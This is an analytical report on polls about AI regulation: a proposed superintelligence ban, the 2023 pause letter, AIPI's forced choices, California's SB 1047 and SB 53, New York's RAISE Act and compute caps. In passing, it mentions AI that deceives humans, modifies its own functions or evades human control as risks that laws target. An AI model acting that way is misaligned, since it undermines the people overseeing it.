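*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, may be broader than its name suggests. It defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The word "match" brings in AI that is only about as capable as a person. Depending on how a regulator read "broad range", the definition might even cover products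 that companies already sell. Roll Call reported that the ban would extend to systems with "precursor" characteristics, such as the ability to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Someone who tells a pollster that companies shouldn't build superintelligence may have something much more remote in mind.

An Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), described the proposed ban as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, where lawmakers had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the ban, but even some people who campaign on AI risk prefer a milder policy. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach".

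### Polls on slowing, pausing and banning

The 2023 letter gave pollsters a specific proposal to ask about. YouGov asked about the pause in three different ways and found 58% to 61% in favor and 19% to 23% against. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, surveyed 2,444 adults from the online panel Prolific in April 2023 and adjusted the results to match the population. It estimated that 51% supported the pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know.

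One of YouGov's versions mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Rethink Priorities wrote only that "some" had, and added that other technology leaders disagreed. Rethink Priorities suggested that its more neutral wording might explain the lower support it found. That may be partly right, but another of YouGov's versions also included a short statement of opposition and still found 60% in favor and 21% against. The two organizations used different panels, which may explain some of the gap.

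In the same survey, 70% of adults wanted a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, so regulation was already much more popular in 2023 than a pause, which 51% supported. The survey also found that 72% worried little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects. Rethink Priorities cautioned that surveys on such an unfamiliar subject might be collecting "pseudo-opinions", much as Converse had argued about politics in general.

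A second series from those years is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, run by the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes toward digital minds. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues, 2024) reported that in 2023, 63% of Americans supported banning AI smarter than humans and 69% supported banning sentient AI. Both figures are higher than the 51% support Rethink Priorities found for a pause of a few months, although a ban is more drastic. One plausible reason is that a pause would delay the next version of something people already use, whereas a ban on smarter-than-human AI takes away nothing they have.

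Support in 2025 and 2026 was at similar levels. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. The institute campaigns for such policies. In September 2026, the progressive firm Data for Progress polled more than 1,300 likely voters on the Sanders and Casar plan. It found that 68% supported the plan and 25% opposed it, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans.

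That 68% is the best evidence that a specific and severe policy can be as popular as the general feeling that AI is moving too fast. But the figure covers both a temporary pause and a permanent ban, so some of the 68% may have wanted only the pause. The poll also came out two weeks before Sanders and Casar unveiled the legislation, when voters could react only to an outline.

Results differed when a poll offered several degrees of caution. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released at the end of September, gave adults four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. A poll reported two weeks earlier in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it.

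| Policy, from least to most drastic | Pollster and year | In favor | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, heavily regulated development | Future of Life Institute, 2025 | nearly three-quarters | no figure given |
| Slow down (one of four options) | Quinnipiac, 2026 | 47% | does not apply |
| The pause proposed in the open letter | YouGov, 2023 | 58–61% | 19–23% |
| The pause proposed in the open letter | Rethink Priorities, 2023 | 51% | 25% |
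| Stop until safety can be evaluated (one of four options) | Quinnipiac, 2026 | 30% | does not apply |
| Pause until safety is proven | Future of Life Institute, 2025 | just under two-thirds | no figure given |
| Ban on AI smarter than humans | AIMS, 2023 | 63% | no figure given |
| Pause on advanced AI plus permanent ban on superintelligence | Data for Progress, 2026 | 68% | 25% |

Support does not fall from the top of this table to the bottom, even though the policies become more drastic. The polls span three years and differ in wording and sponsor, so small differences mean little. The largest gap is in support for halting development until it is safe, which was just under two-thirds in the Future of Life Institute's poll and 30% in Quinnipiac's. The fairly obvious reason is that Quinnipiac's respondents could choose to slow down instead.

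In the Quinnipiac poll, the 30% and 47% together make 77% who wanted companies to stop or slow down. An AP-NORC poll conducted at about the same time found that only 64% thought AI was developing too fast. If both polls are right, at least an eighth of adults want companies to slow down or stop even though they don't think the pace is too fast. This reverses the expected pattern, in which people hold the general attitude but balk at the action. But Quinnipiac asked what companies should do, and a person can want companies to be more careful without wanting a law that requires it.

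Quinnipiac also found that 52% of adults were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. A ban on superintelligence mainly addresses the fear that AI will escape human control. People who worry more about criminals or hostile governments using AI may support the ban too, but they have a reason to look for other policies.

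### The AI Policy Institute's survey

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that promotes regulation of advanced AI, compared the alternatives directly in a survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. It wrote the questions itself. The respondents came from opt-in web panels supplied by Cint Exchange, whose members sign up to take surveys, so they were not a random sample of the population. AIPI weighted the sample by gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks.

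AIPI reports a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. This covers only random sampling error, not differences between people who join survey panels and other voters. In 2023 AIPI paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions word for word, and the results were close. That is reassuring about the panel, although YouGov's respondents also sign up for surveys. Repeating the same questions also can't show whether their wording is slanted.

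The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full text of three forced choices, built from three policies:

- *No regulation.* Responsibility for illegal activity would fall on the users of AI models, and the companies that make the models would face no additional regulation.
- *Regulatory guardrails.* Companies would have to implement safety measures and security standards for their most advanced models, including guardrails to prevent AI from being used to create bioweapons and from evading human control.
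- *Ban.* Building systems more powerful than today's would be illegal "for the time being", until further research proved that such systems would be safe.

| Choice | Stricter option | Milder option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Ban or guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |

Majorities in both parties preferred the ban to no regulation, Republicans by 56% to 24% and Democrats by 73% to 11%. But the ban lost heavily to guardrails in both parties, with 18% of Republicans and 26% of Democrats choosing it.

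AIPI describes its forced choices as pairing each option "against its strongest objection", but the wording of these three does not seem to fit that description. The ban option does not mention that a ban might delay new medicines, cost investors money or let China catch up, and the no-regulation option includes no argument in its favor, such as faster innovation. The results show which policy people prefer when they know only what each would do, and provide little evidence of how any of the policies would fare against an organized opponent.

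Earlier questions may also have influenced the answers. In the published order, respondents reached the ban questions after more than a dozen others on AI policy, several of which mentioned bioweapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. One asked them to agree that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI and that Congress should address it. These questions might have made respondents more likely to reject the option of no regulation. Their effect on the choice between a ban and guardrails is less clear, since both are meant to address the danger.

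The survey also asked the same voters whether they agreed with something close to a ban, that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Eighty-two percent agreed and 8% disagreed. By comparison, 63% favored the ban when the alternative was no regulation, and 21% favored it when the alternative was guardrails. People's tendency to agree with statements probably inflated the 82%. The statement also set a different threshold (smarter than humans, rather than more powerful than today's systems) and didn't mention making anything illegal. Still, a campaigner could cite any of the three numbers as the public's view of halting AI until it is safe.

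### How a ban can beat no regulation and lose to standards

The 63–17 and 21–66 results don't contradict each other. Among voters, 63% chose the ban over no regulation, but only 21% chose it over guardrails. AIPI notes in its toplines when it put a question to only part of the sample, and it has no such note for these three, so the same people apparently answered all of them. If they did, at least 42% of voters, or two-thirds of the ban's supporters in the first question, didn't choose it in the second. At most 13% of voters could have moved to "not sure", so at least 29% picked the ban over no regulation and then picked guardrails over the ban.

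These people may have kept the same ranking throughout, with guardrails first, the ban second and no regulation last. Excluding those who were unsure, 91% of AIPI's respondents preferred guardrails to no regulation, 79% preferred the ban to no regulation, and 76% preferred guardrails to the ban. The following invented group of 100 voters gives exactly those figures and shows how this ranking can produce them.

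| First choice | Second choice | Last choice | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Ban | No regulation | 55 |
| Ban | Guardrails | No regulation | 24 |
| Guardrails | No regulation | Ban | 12 |
| No regulation | Guardrails | Ban | 9 |

The 79 voters in the first two rows choose the ban over no regulation, but only the 24 in the second row prefer it to guardrails. The other 55 sincerely preferred the ban to no regulation, but it was their second choice. Other mixes of rankings would also fit the data, but no mix that fits has more than about a quarter of the voters with an opinion putting the ban first.

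AIPI concludes that the ban's win looks more like "a refusal of the unregulated alternative" than a call for prohibition. The numbers support this reading, which also suits an organization that favors mandatory standards. But a Quinnipiac University poll found much the same thing, with 47% choosing slowing down and 30% choosing stopping.

The value of the ban's second-choice support depends on who sets the alternatives. A ballot measure gives voters a yes-or-no choice between a new law and the existing one, so second choices count in full. But existing law may already regulate AI. California, for instance, has a law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, according to Fortune, and a voter who thinks this is adequate may see no need for more. In a legislature, anyone can offer an amendment or a rival bill. A company that wanted to defeat a ban could endorse mandatory standards,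 and most of the ban's supporters would accept them, according to AIPI's figures.

Supporters of a ban could fairly object to how AIPI described the guardrails. Respondents read that companies would have to prevent AI from evading human control, which sounds as though companies know how. Yet AIPI's summary of the wider debate lists, among the arguments for regulation, that keeping AI under human control is still "an unsolved problem". The main argument for a ban is that guardrails might not work, but the comparison presents them as if they would. A fairer question might add that experts disagree about whether any existing safety measure can control a much more powerful system. The ban would probably get more than 21% on that question, though perhaps still not enough to win.

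Sanders and Casar's plan also combines the two options in AIPI's question, a ban and guardrails. Its pause would end once a federal agency had written safety rules, so a voter who prefers guardrails to a ban could support it as a way to put guardrails in place first. This may partly explain why 68% of Data for Progress's respondents supported the plan, while 21% of AIPI's chose a ban over guardrails. The plan's permanent ban on superintelligence is harder to reconcile with a preference for guardrails, and opponents would probably attack that part.

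### Slower progress, China and the missing price

Pollsters have often asked whether people would accept slower AI development in return for safety, and majorities nearly always say yes. Quinnipiac found in September 2026 that 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed it. A 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy think tank, found that 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. In the 2025 Axios Harris 100 Poll, as reported in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*, 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if that meant slower progress, and 23% favored speed.

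The apparent trade-off in these three questions hardly exists for most respondents, because about two-thirds of adults already think AI is developing too fast. Telling them that a rule would slow it down is closer to naming a benefit than a drawback. The questions really test only people who like the current pace or want a faster one, and the results suggest that many of them would accept some delay.

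The China objection is a stronger test, because someone who wants AI to slow down can still fear that another country won't. President Trump, who opposes a slowdown for this reason, said in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar said that some critics, including people in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. To address this, the bill directs the government to seek such an agreement.

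Early polls suggested that voters were not much swayed by the objection that slowing AI would let China get ahead. In AIPI polling reported by TIME in 2024, a large majority of voters were skeptical that the United States should race ahead without domestic limits to compete with China. Balara (2025), writing for Fox News, reported that 8 in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach to developing AI, while 2 in 10 preferred advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China.

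RMG Research found a much smaller gap when it asked which was the bigger risk, with 43% choosing limited regulation and 33% strict regulation. Both pollsters mentioned China, so that alone can't explain why Fox found a lead of about 60 points and RMG a lead of 10. Fox asked respondents to choose between being careful and being fast, and few people object to being careful. RMG called the cautious policy "strict regulation" and linked it directly to the risk of a Chinese lead. Support for caution therefore looks weaker when caution means a particular kind of government action with a particular danger. Giving both wordings to comparable groups in an experiment could confirm this.

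People can also take China's progress seriously without wanting the United States to hurry. In 2024, America's New Majority Project, a polling project founded by the former Republican House speaker Newt Gingrich, found that 66% of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development, while 19% preferred policies that allow it. Support for limits was almost the same among Republicans (66%) and Democrats (64%). In the same poll, 43% agreed that Chinese leadership in AI was a greater risk to safety than rapid development in the United States. At least 9% must therefore have held both views, and probably many more did.

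Voters can support a pause and still worry about China if they want China slowed down too. In AIPI's survey, 71% said AI policy should prioritize keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17% prioritized developers' freedom to innovate. Voters supported restrictions on sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries by 64% to 16%. Citing China as a reason not to pause may therefore persuade some voters to support stricter export controls instead of faster development at home.

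AIPI came closest to testing the full objection in a question about shared international safety standards. Respondents read that such agreements could constrain American companies, give foreign governments influence over them, and slow progress "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". Fifty-five percent supported the standards and 26% opposed them. Of the 15 measures that AIPI compared by party, this one had the least support among both Democrats (55%) and Republicans (49%). The China argument may have lowered support, but so may distrust of foreign governments, and AIPI didn't publish a version of the question without the objections. The same argument would probably reduce support for a pause more than it would for standards, because a pause would give China more time to catch up.

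None of the questions about speed or China includes a personal loss that respondents could picture, like the higher grocery and gasoline bills in the campaigns over food labels and carbon fees. The questions cover effects on an industry (slower progress) or a country (a Chinese lead). A pollster could instead ask whether people would support a pause if it delayed a new cancer treatment by three years, or if retirement accounts invested in technology companies lost a tenth of their value. Casar seems aware of the concern about medical delays, since he stressed that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke of the technology's potential for "medical breakthroughs".

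Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that people who expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause. At the time, 48% expected more good and 31% more harm. In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll asked a narrower question, about AI's effect on people's day-to-day lives, and found that 34% expected more good and 53% more harm. This suggests that opponents of a pause would now first have to persuade many voters that they would lose something from one.

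## California's SB 1047 and its conflicting polls

California's Senate Bill 1047 was much milder than a pause. It would have let companies keep training more powerful AI as long as they took precautions against catastrophes. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Polls of Californians that summer put support for the bill between 28% and 70%.

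### What the bill required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote the bill to apply only to very large AI models. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if that took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The American Prospect, a progressive magazine, reported in August 2024 that no known model was estimated to have cost $100 million to train.

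The bill targeted "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks or crimes by poorly supervised AI that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause a critical harm, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. Developers would have made that judgment without needing the government's permission. From 2026, outside auditors would have checked their compliance every year. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

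The attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage, theft or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

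### Three polls of California voters

In July 2024, AIPI, the pro-regulation think tank that compared a ban with guardrails in 2026, polled Californians about SB 1047. The Future of Life Institute published the full questions as *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). In August, the California Chamber of Commerce, a business group that opposed the bill, promoted a poll by the firm Bold Decision, which Rosenblatt (2024) summarized in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*. After critics objected to the earlier polls, AIPI wrote new questions in September with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who opposed the bill. AIPI published the results as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

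| | AIPI | Bold Decision | AIPI and Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | July 9 | August 9–12 | September 13–14 |
| Online sample | 1,000 California voters | 1,005 likely California voters | 1,018 likely California voters |
| Behind the poll | AIPI | promoted by the California Chamber of Commerce | AIPI, with a critic of the bill |
| What the question said the bill would do | require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they took no "appropriate precautions" | create a state agency to decide how companies can develop AI, and fine small startups that disobey it | require safety protocols, audits and certified compliance, create a state board, and let the attorney general sue |
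| Arguments in the question | both sides | opponents only | both sides |
| Support | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| Oppose | 20% | 46% | 25% |
| Net support (support minus opposition) | +39 | −18 | +37 |

In another survey on August 4 and 5, AIPI found 65% in favor and 25% opposed, for net support of +40. Bold Decision began interviewing four days later and found net support of −18. Public opinion can't have moved that much between the polls, and the margins of error were between three and just over five points, so most of the 58-point gap must come from the questions. In late August, The American Prospect reported a further AIPI survey with 70% in favor.

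### How the descriptions compare with the bill

Bold Decision's question said small startups might have to "pay tens of millions of dollars in fines". The amount is plausible, but the bill didn't apply to small companies. Its threshold was $100 million in computing power to train one model, and a company that can spend that much isn't small, though it might still call itself a startup. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, described the threshold in the July 3 version of the bill, so it wasn't a late addition. A first violation could bring a $20 million penalty only if the model had cost at least $200 million to train.

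The fine-tuning rule came closest to affecting smaller companies. If a company spent $10 million on fine-tuning and a court based the penalty on that amount alone, the maximum for a first violation would be about $1 million, far below the "tens of millions" in the poll question.

The question also said the fines would be for not implementing "orders from state bureaucrats". Under the final bill, developers would have written their own safety protocols, and the large penalties would have applied to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The claim about a new agency had more basis, because at the time of the poll the bill would have created a Frontier Model Division to oversee compliance. According to Bustamante, Wiener removed the division on August 15, three days after the poll ended, though the final bill still created a state board.

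The question did not mention safety tests or catastrophes. Just before it, respondents had read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. Wiener said the question "describes a made-up bill no one is authoring." A spokesperson for the Chamber told The American Prospect that the wording came directly from the bill's language on penalties.

AIPI's July question described testing and liability accurately but left out the cost threshold, the shutdown requirement and the new division. Its wording also favored the bill, since few people oppose "appropriate precautions". Respondents still supported the bill by 59% to 20% after hearing that it might push companies out of California and would hurt small developers most, which were also the Chamber's main complaints. AIPI attributed these complaints to opponents and included the supporters' case, whereas Bold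 Decision stated the startup fines as fact and gave no reply. That difference probably affected the results more than the complaints themselves did.

The September description was closest to the bill, and everything it listed is in the final text. It omitted the $100 million threshold, which would probably have reassured some people, and the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. It included the bill's official title, which contains the words "Safe and Secure Innovation". The opposing argument was that SB 1047 could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, which anyone can use and modify. That may be a researcher's best objection, but an advertising campaign would be more likely to focus on jobs and fines. The 62% is a good estimate of support after a fairly balanced description, but not of how the bill would have done against a well-funded campaign.

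The bill's supporters also commissioned polls with one-sided descriptions. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) asked 800 likely voters in May about a proposal to make companies test the most powerful AI systems before release. Companies would have to add "reasonable safeguards" if tests showed that a system could help shut down the power grid or create biological weapons. The question gave no opposing argument, and 77% supported the proposal. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, paid for the poll. In September another sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, had YouGov put almost the same description to 1,136 registered voters nationwide. YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) found 78% in favor and 12% opposed.

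Support was 15 points higher than the September poll's 62% with the sponsors' description and 34 points lower with the Chamber's. Jayson Lusk had similarly found that negative advertisements about food labels moved people more than positive ones. But the Chamber's question was also less accurate than the sponsors', so this comparison doesn't show that criticism sways people more than equally accurate praise.

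### Whether further arguments reduced support

The September poll included two more questions about the bill, both asking which side people agreed with more. One added arguments, including the opponents' view that AI laws should deal with current harms and that the federal government should handle long-term risks. The other named prominent supporters and critics and summarized their reasons.

| Question in September 2024 | For the bill or its supporters | Against the bill or with its critics | Net |
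|---|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose the bill | 62% | 25% | +37 |
| Agree with which side, after more arguments | 54% | 28% | +26 |
| Agree with which side, after named supporters and critics | 48% | 33% | +15 |

The net lead for the bill's side fell by 11 points at each step. These drops resemble the one KFF found when it told people about drawbacks of single-payer health insurance, but they may not show that support fell. KFF asked whether people would still support the plan, while AIPI didn't repeat its original question. Someone can support a bill but think its opponents have the better arguments or be reluctant to side with a particular celebrity.

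AIPI's earlier polls provide a partial check because they also covered both the bill and the arguments. In July, net support for the bill was +39, and supporters' arguments led by 41 points. In early August, the figures were +40 and +54. Asking about arguments didn't reduce the bill's lead in either poll, so the first drop in September was probably at least partly a response to the new objections. In the earlier wording, opponents accused supporters of "fear mongering", which may have put some people off. The arguments written with Ball may also have been better.

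The second drop may have more to do with the names in the question. Agreement with the bill's side fell from 61% to 50% among Democrats but barely changed among Republicans, going from 46% to 47%. The question named two Democrats as critics: Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, and London Breed, then mayor of San Francisco. The supporters included Elon Musk, who had moved to the right, but also a large labor union and most of the state legislature. Some Democrats may have followed their party's leaders. The question also mentioned vague language and the burden on startups, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the names.

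AIPI could have measured any loss of support by asking people again at the end whether they supported the bill, or by giving the three questions to separate random groups. The pro-bill side led by 15 points even on the least favorable question, so nothing in the September poll suggests that the bill would have lost its lead under scrutiny, although its support might have fallen below 50%.

### What voters knew beforehand

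Bold Decision reported that 87% of likely voters had heard "a lot" or "some" about AI, but the July survey didn't ask whether they had already heard of SB 1047. Many people seem to have formed an opinion of the bill during the interview.

In the July survey, 22% of respondents weren't sure whether they supported the bill. After questions about eight of its provisions, 38% weren't sure whether their legislators should vote for it, and 34% weren't sure whether Newsom should sign it. 47% wanted their legislators to vote yes, 12 points fewer than had supported the bill. People seem to have been more willing to approve of a description of the bill than to tell politicians how to act on it.

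Leaving out the "not sure" option can hide this uncertainty. YouGov's national poll let respondents choose only whether Newsom should sign the bill or reject it, and 80% wanted him to sign. In AIPI's July poll, 52% favored signing and 14% favored a veto. Excluding undecided respondents raises AIPI's figure for signing to 79%. The two polls covered different populations, but the missing option could explain almost all of the difference between their results.

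Opinions about who should regulate AI also depended on the wording. Bold Decision found that 51% preferred federal policies and 25% preferred state ones. When AIPI and Ball asked what California should do if Congress remained inactive, 47% wanted the state to take the lead and 34% wanted only the federal government to regulate AI.

### Opinion and the veto

Polls were part of the debate in Sacramento. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that protection from AI's risks was "polling at astronomical rates". The Chamber got its poll into Politico's California newsletter just before the final votes. Lawmakers passed the bill anyway, 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate.

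Public support did less to protect the bill's provisions. In AIPI's early-August survey, 56% wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division and 16% wanted to remove it. Respondents also favored enforcing safety standards before any harm occurred over holding companies liable only after a catastrophe, by 69% to 17%. Ten days later Wiener removed the division and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before a catastrophe. He had been negotiating with AI companies and other critics whose objections could affect the bill's chances. AIPI was campaigning for the stronger version at the time, but even if its wording slanted the results considerably, they would still show little public demand for the changes.

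In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give people "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards even to a large system's basic functions, whether or not anyone used the system in a high-risk setting. He called for rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do, but accepted that California should act before a major catastrophe and might need to act alone.

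Newsom's objection was almost the opposite of the Chamber's. He objected that the law left out smaller models, while Bold Decision warned in its poll question that the law would punish small startups. Newsom didn't mention polls or public opinion in his veto message, but that is only weak evidence that they played no part, since governors usually justify vetoes on policy grounds whatever else influenced them.

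The industry's influence is easier to see. Two weeks before the veto, Newsom said of California's position in AI, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). In the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), he said the fate of SB 1047 depended on "who the last person on the call was". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hired a lobbyist close to Newsom, and Pelosi and eight other Democrats in Congress publicly opposed the bill. Supporters of the bill, including Hollywood actors, also lobbied. Thad Kousser, a political scientist quoted in KQED's *California Blinks* (2024), suggested that a veto might have seemed safer to officials who couldn't judge the bill's technical effects.

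The bill's sponsors tried to use public opinion. Economic Security Project Action published *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) 11 days before the veto. But even 80% support puts little pressure on a governor when an issue has low salience. In AIPI's July survey, 47% said their representative's support for SB 1047 would make no difference to their vote. Another 38% said it would make them more likely to vote for that representative, though people often exaggerate how much a single issue will affect their vote.

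### The narrower laws that followed

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he also set up a working group on AI, which recommended transparency requirements and protections for whistleblowers. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on the group's report. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

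The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor", SB 1047. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, but doesn't set standards for what it must contain. It left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, yearly outside audits and ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but lawmakers dropped them to address opponents' concerns. They also lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Under SB 1047, a developer whose model cost $1 billion to train could have faced a $100 million penalty for a first violation.

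SB 53 doesn't seem to have prompted similarly conflicting polls, so it is hard to say whether voters preferred it to SB 1047. In AIPI's July 2024 survey, 73% supported requiring an emergency shutdown capability, so public opposition doesn't explain why that provision disappeared. Independent audits came back in a different form in September 2026, when Newsom signed two bills that set up a framework for auditing AI systems.

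New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was similarly narrowed after the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing nearly all of it with the text of SB 53, and lawmakers negotiated some stronger provisions back in, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Hochul signed the act that December, with the agreed changes to follow in 2026.

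| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act, with agreed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies under the full rules | those whose models pass thresholds for computing power and its cost | those that pass a computing threshold and have over $500 million in annual revenue | depends on revenue, not computing cost |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | yes | no | no |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
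| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The RAISE Act penalty figures come from Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*, which reports that the legislature's version had allowed penalties of $10 million and $30 million. The switch from computing costs to revenue as the test for coverage also matters, because some AI developers raise billions from investors but earn very little. City & State New York reported that the original rule would have covered more of these companies, as well as Chinese developers with lower revenues.

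*NEW POLL* (Shelter, 2025) reported that 84% of 1,002 registered voters in New York supported the legislature's version of the RAISE Act in May 2025 and 8% opposed it. Shelter's firm, Beacon Research, conducted the survey, and the article ran as sponsored content without naming a client. The survey described the act much as the favorable polls on SB 1047 had described that bill, with tests for catastrophic risks and "reasonable safeguards" before release. The article also reported that 64% would be more likely to vote for a candidate who backed the act and 4% would be less likely.

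Hochul sought a rewrite despite those figures. The legislature's version would have prevented companies from releasing unsafe models, whereas the agreed language only requires a warning in the developer's safety plan. The 84% doesn't show support for that compromise, because Beacon polled seven months before it existed. Many of the same voters might have accepted the weaker version too, but a poll question about it would have had to say that companies could still release a model after warning that it was unsafe.

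## Licensing, review before release and limits on computing power

California and New York ended up with laws that make companies write safety plans but let the companies decide whether to release a model. Three stronger kinds of rule would reduce that control. Licensing requires a developer to get government permission before building or releasing certain AI systems. Pre-release review requires the government or outside experts to examine a model before the public can use it. A compute cap limits the computing power a company may use to train a model. Licensing and review have majority support in polls, often by wider margins than the view that AI is moving too fast. But few of the questions mention what happens when a model fails, and the question closest to a compute cap drew a less enthusiastic response.

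### What each law would have to settle

Suppose Congress required companies to submit large models to a federal office for testing sixty days before release. If the office could only publish its findings, a company could still release a model that had failed. If the office could block a release, the review would work as a licensing requirement. If companies needed approval before training, the office would have to judge a plan because there would be no model to test yet.

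| | Licensing | Pre-release review | Compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | developers of systems above some line, such as training cost or dangerous abilities | the same | anyone who trains a large model |
| Who decides | a government agency | government testers or outside experts | the legislature, or an agency, when it sets the number |
| What leads to refusal | the developer can't show that the system is safe enough | a failed test, if the reviewer can block release | going over the number, however safe the model |
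| Who pays | developers through fees, or taxpayers | developers or taxpayers, for the testing | developers, who lose the larger models, and taxpayers, for monitoring |

Delays at an understaffed agency also have different effects under these rules. Companies have to wait for the agency to process their license applications, but a model may be released untested if the agency can't finish its review before a fixed deadline.

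The federal government has so far chosen voluntary review. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary framework for government review of advanced models before release, according to Mintz's *AI* (2026), a law firm's newsletter. Companies are supposed to submit models 30 days before a full public release so that the government can assess their "advanced cyber capabilities" (Burg and Worcester, *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*, 2026). In late September, Trump announced that industry leaders had agreed to further voluntary measures, including third-party safety assessments, in place of new federal rules (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds*, 2026).

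### A cap of 10^26 operations

A compute cap could turn SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations into a ceiling. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed to train a language model as six times its parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times its tokens (the fragments of text it trains on). With 1 trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives

6 × 10^12 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations,

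which is just under the cap. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations and break the law.

If one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a company with 20,000 of them would reach the cap in about 145 days and spend about $140 million.

A cap on computing power appeals mainly because nobody has to decide whether a model is safe. An inspector with access to a company's computing records could check how much it used, and the company couldn't win an exemption by arguing that its tests were good enough. But computing power is only a proxy for danger, so a cap would stop harmless large models and miss dangerous smaller ones, which is the gap Newsom saw in SB 1047.

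A fixed cap would also get weaker over time. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that takes 4 × 10^26 operations to train today would fit under the cap in two years. Lawmakers who wanted to hold AI at a certain level would have to keep lowering the cap. They would also have to decide whether fine-tuning counts toward the total. If it didn't, a company could stop just short of the cap and call the rest of the training fine-tuning.

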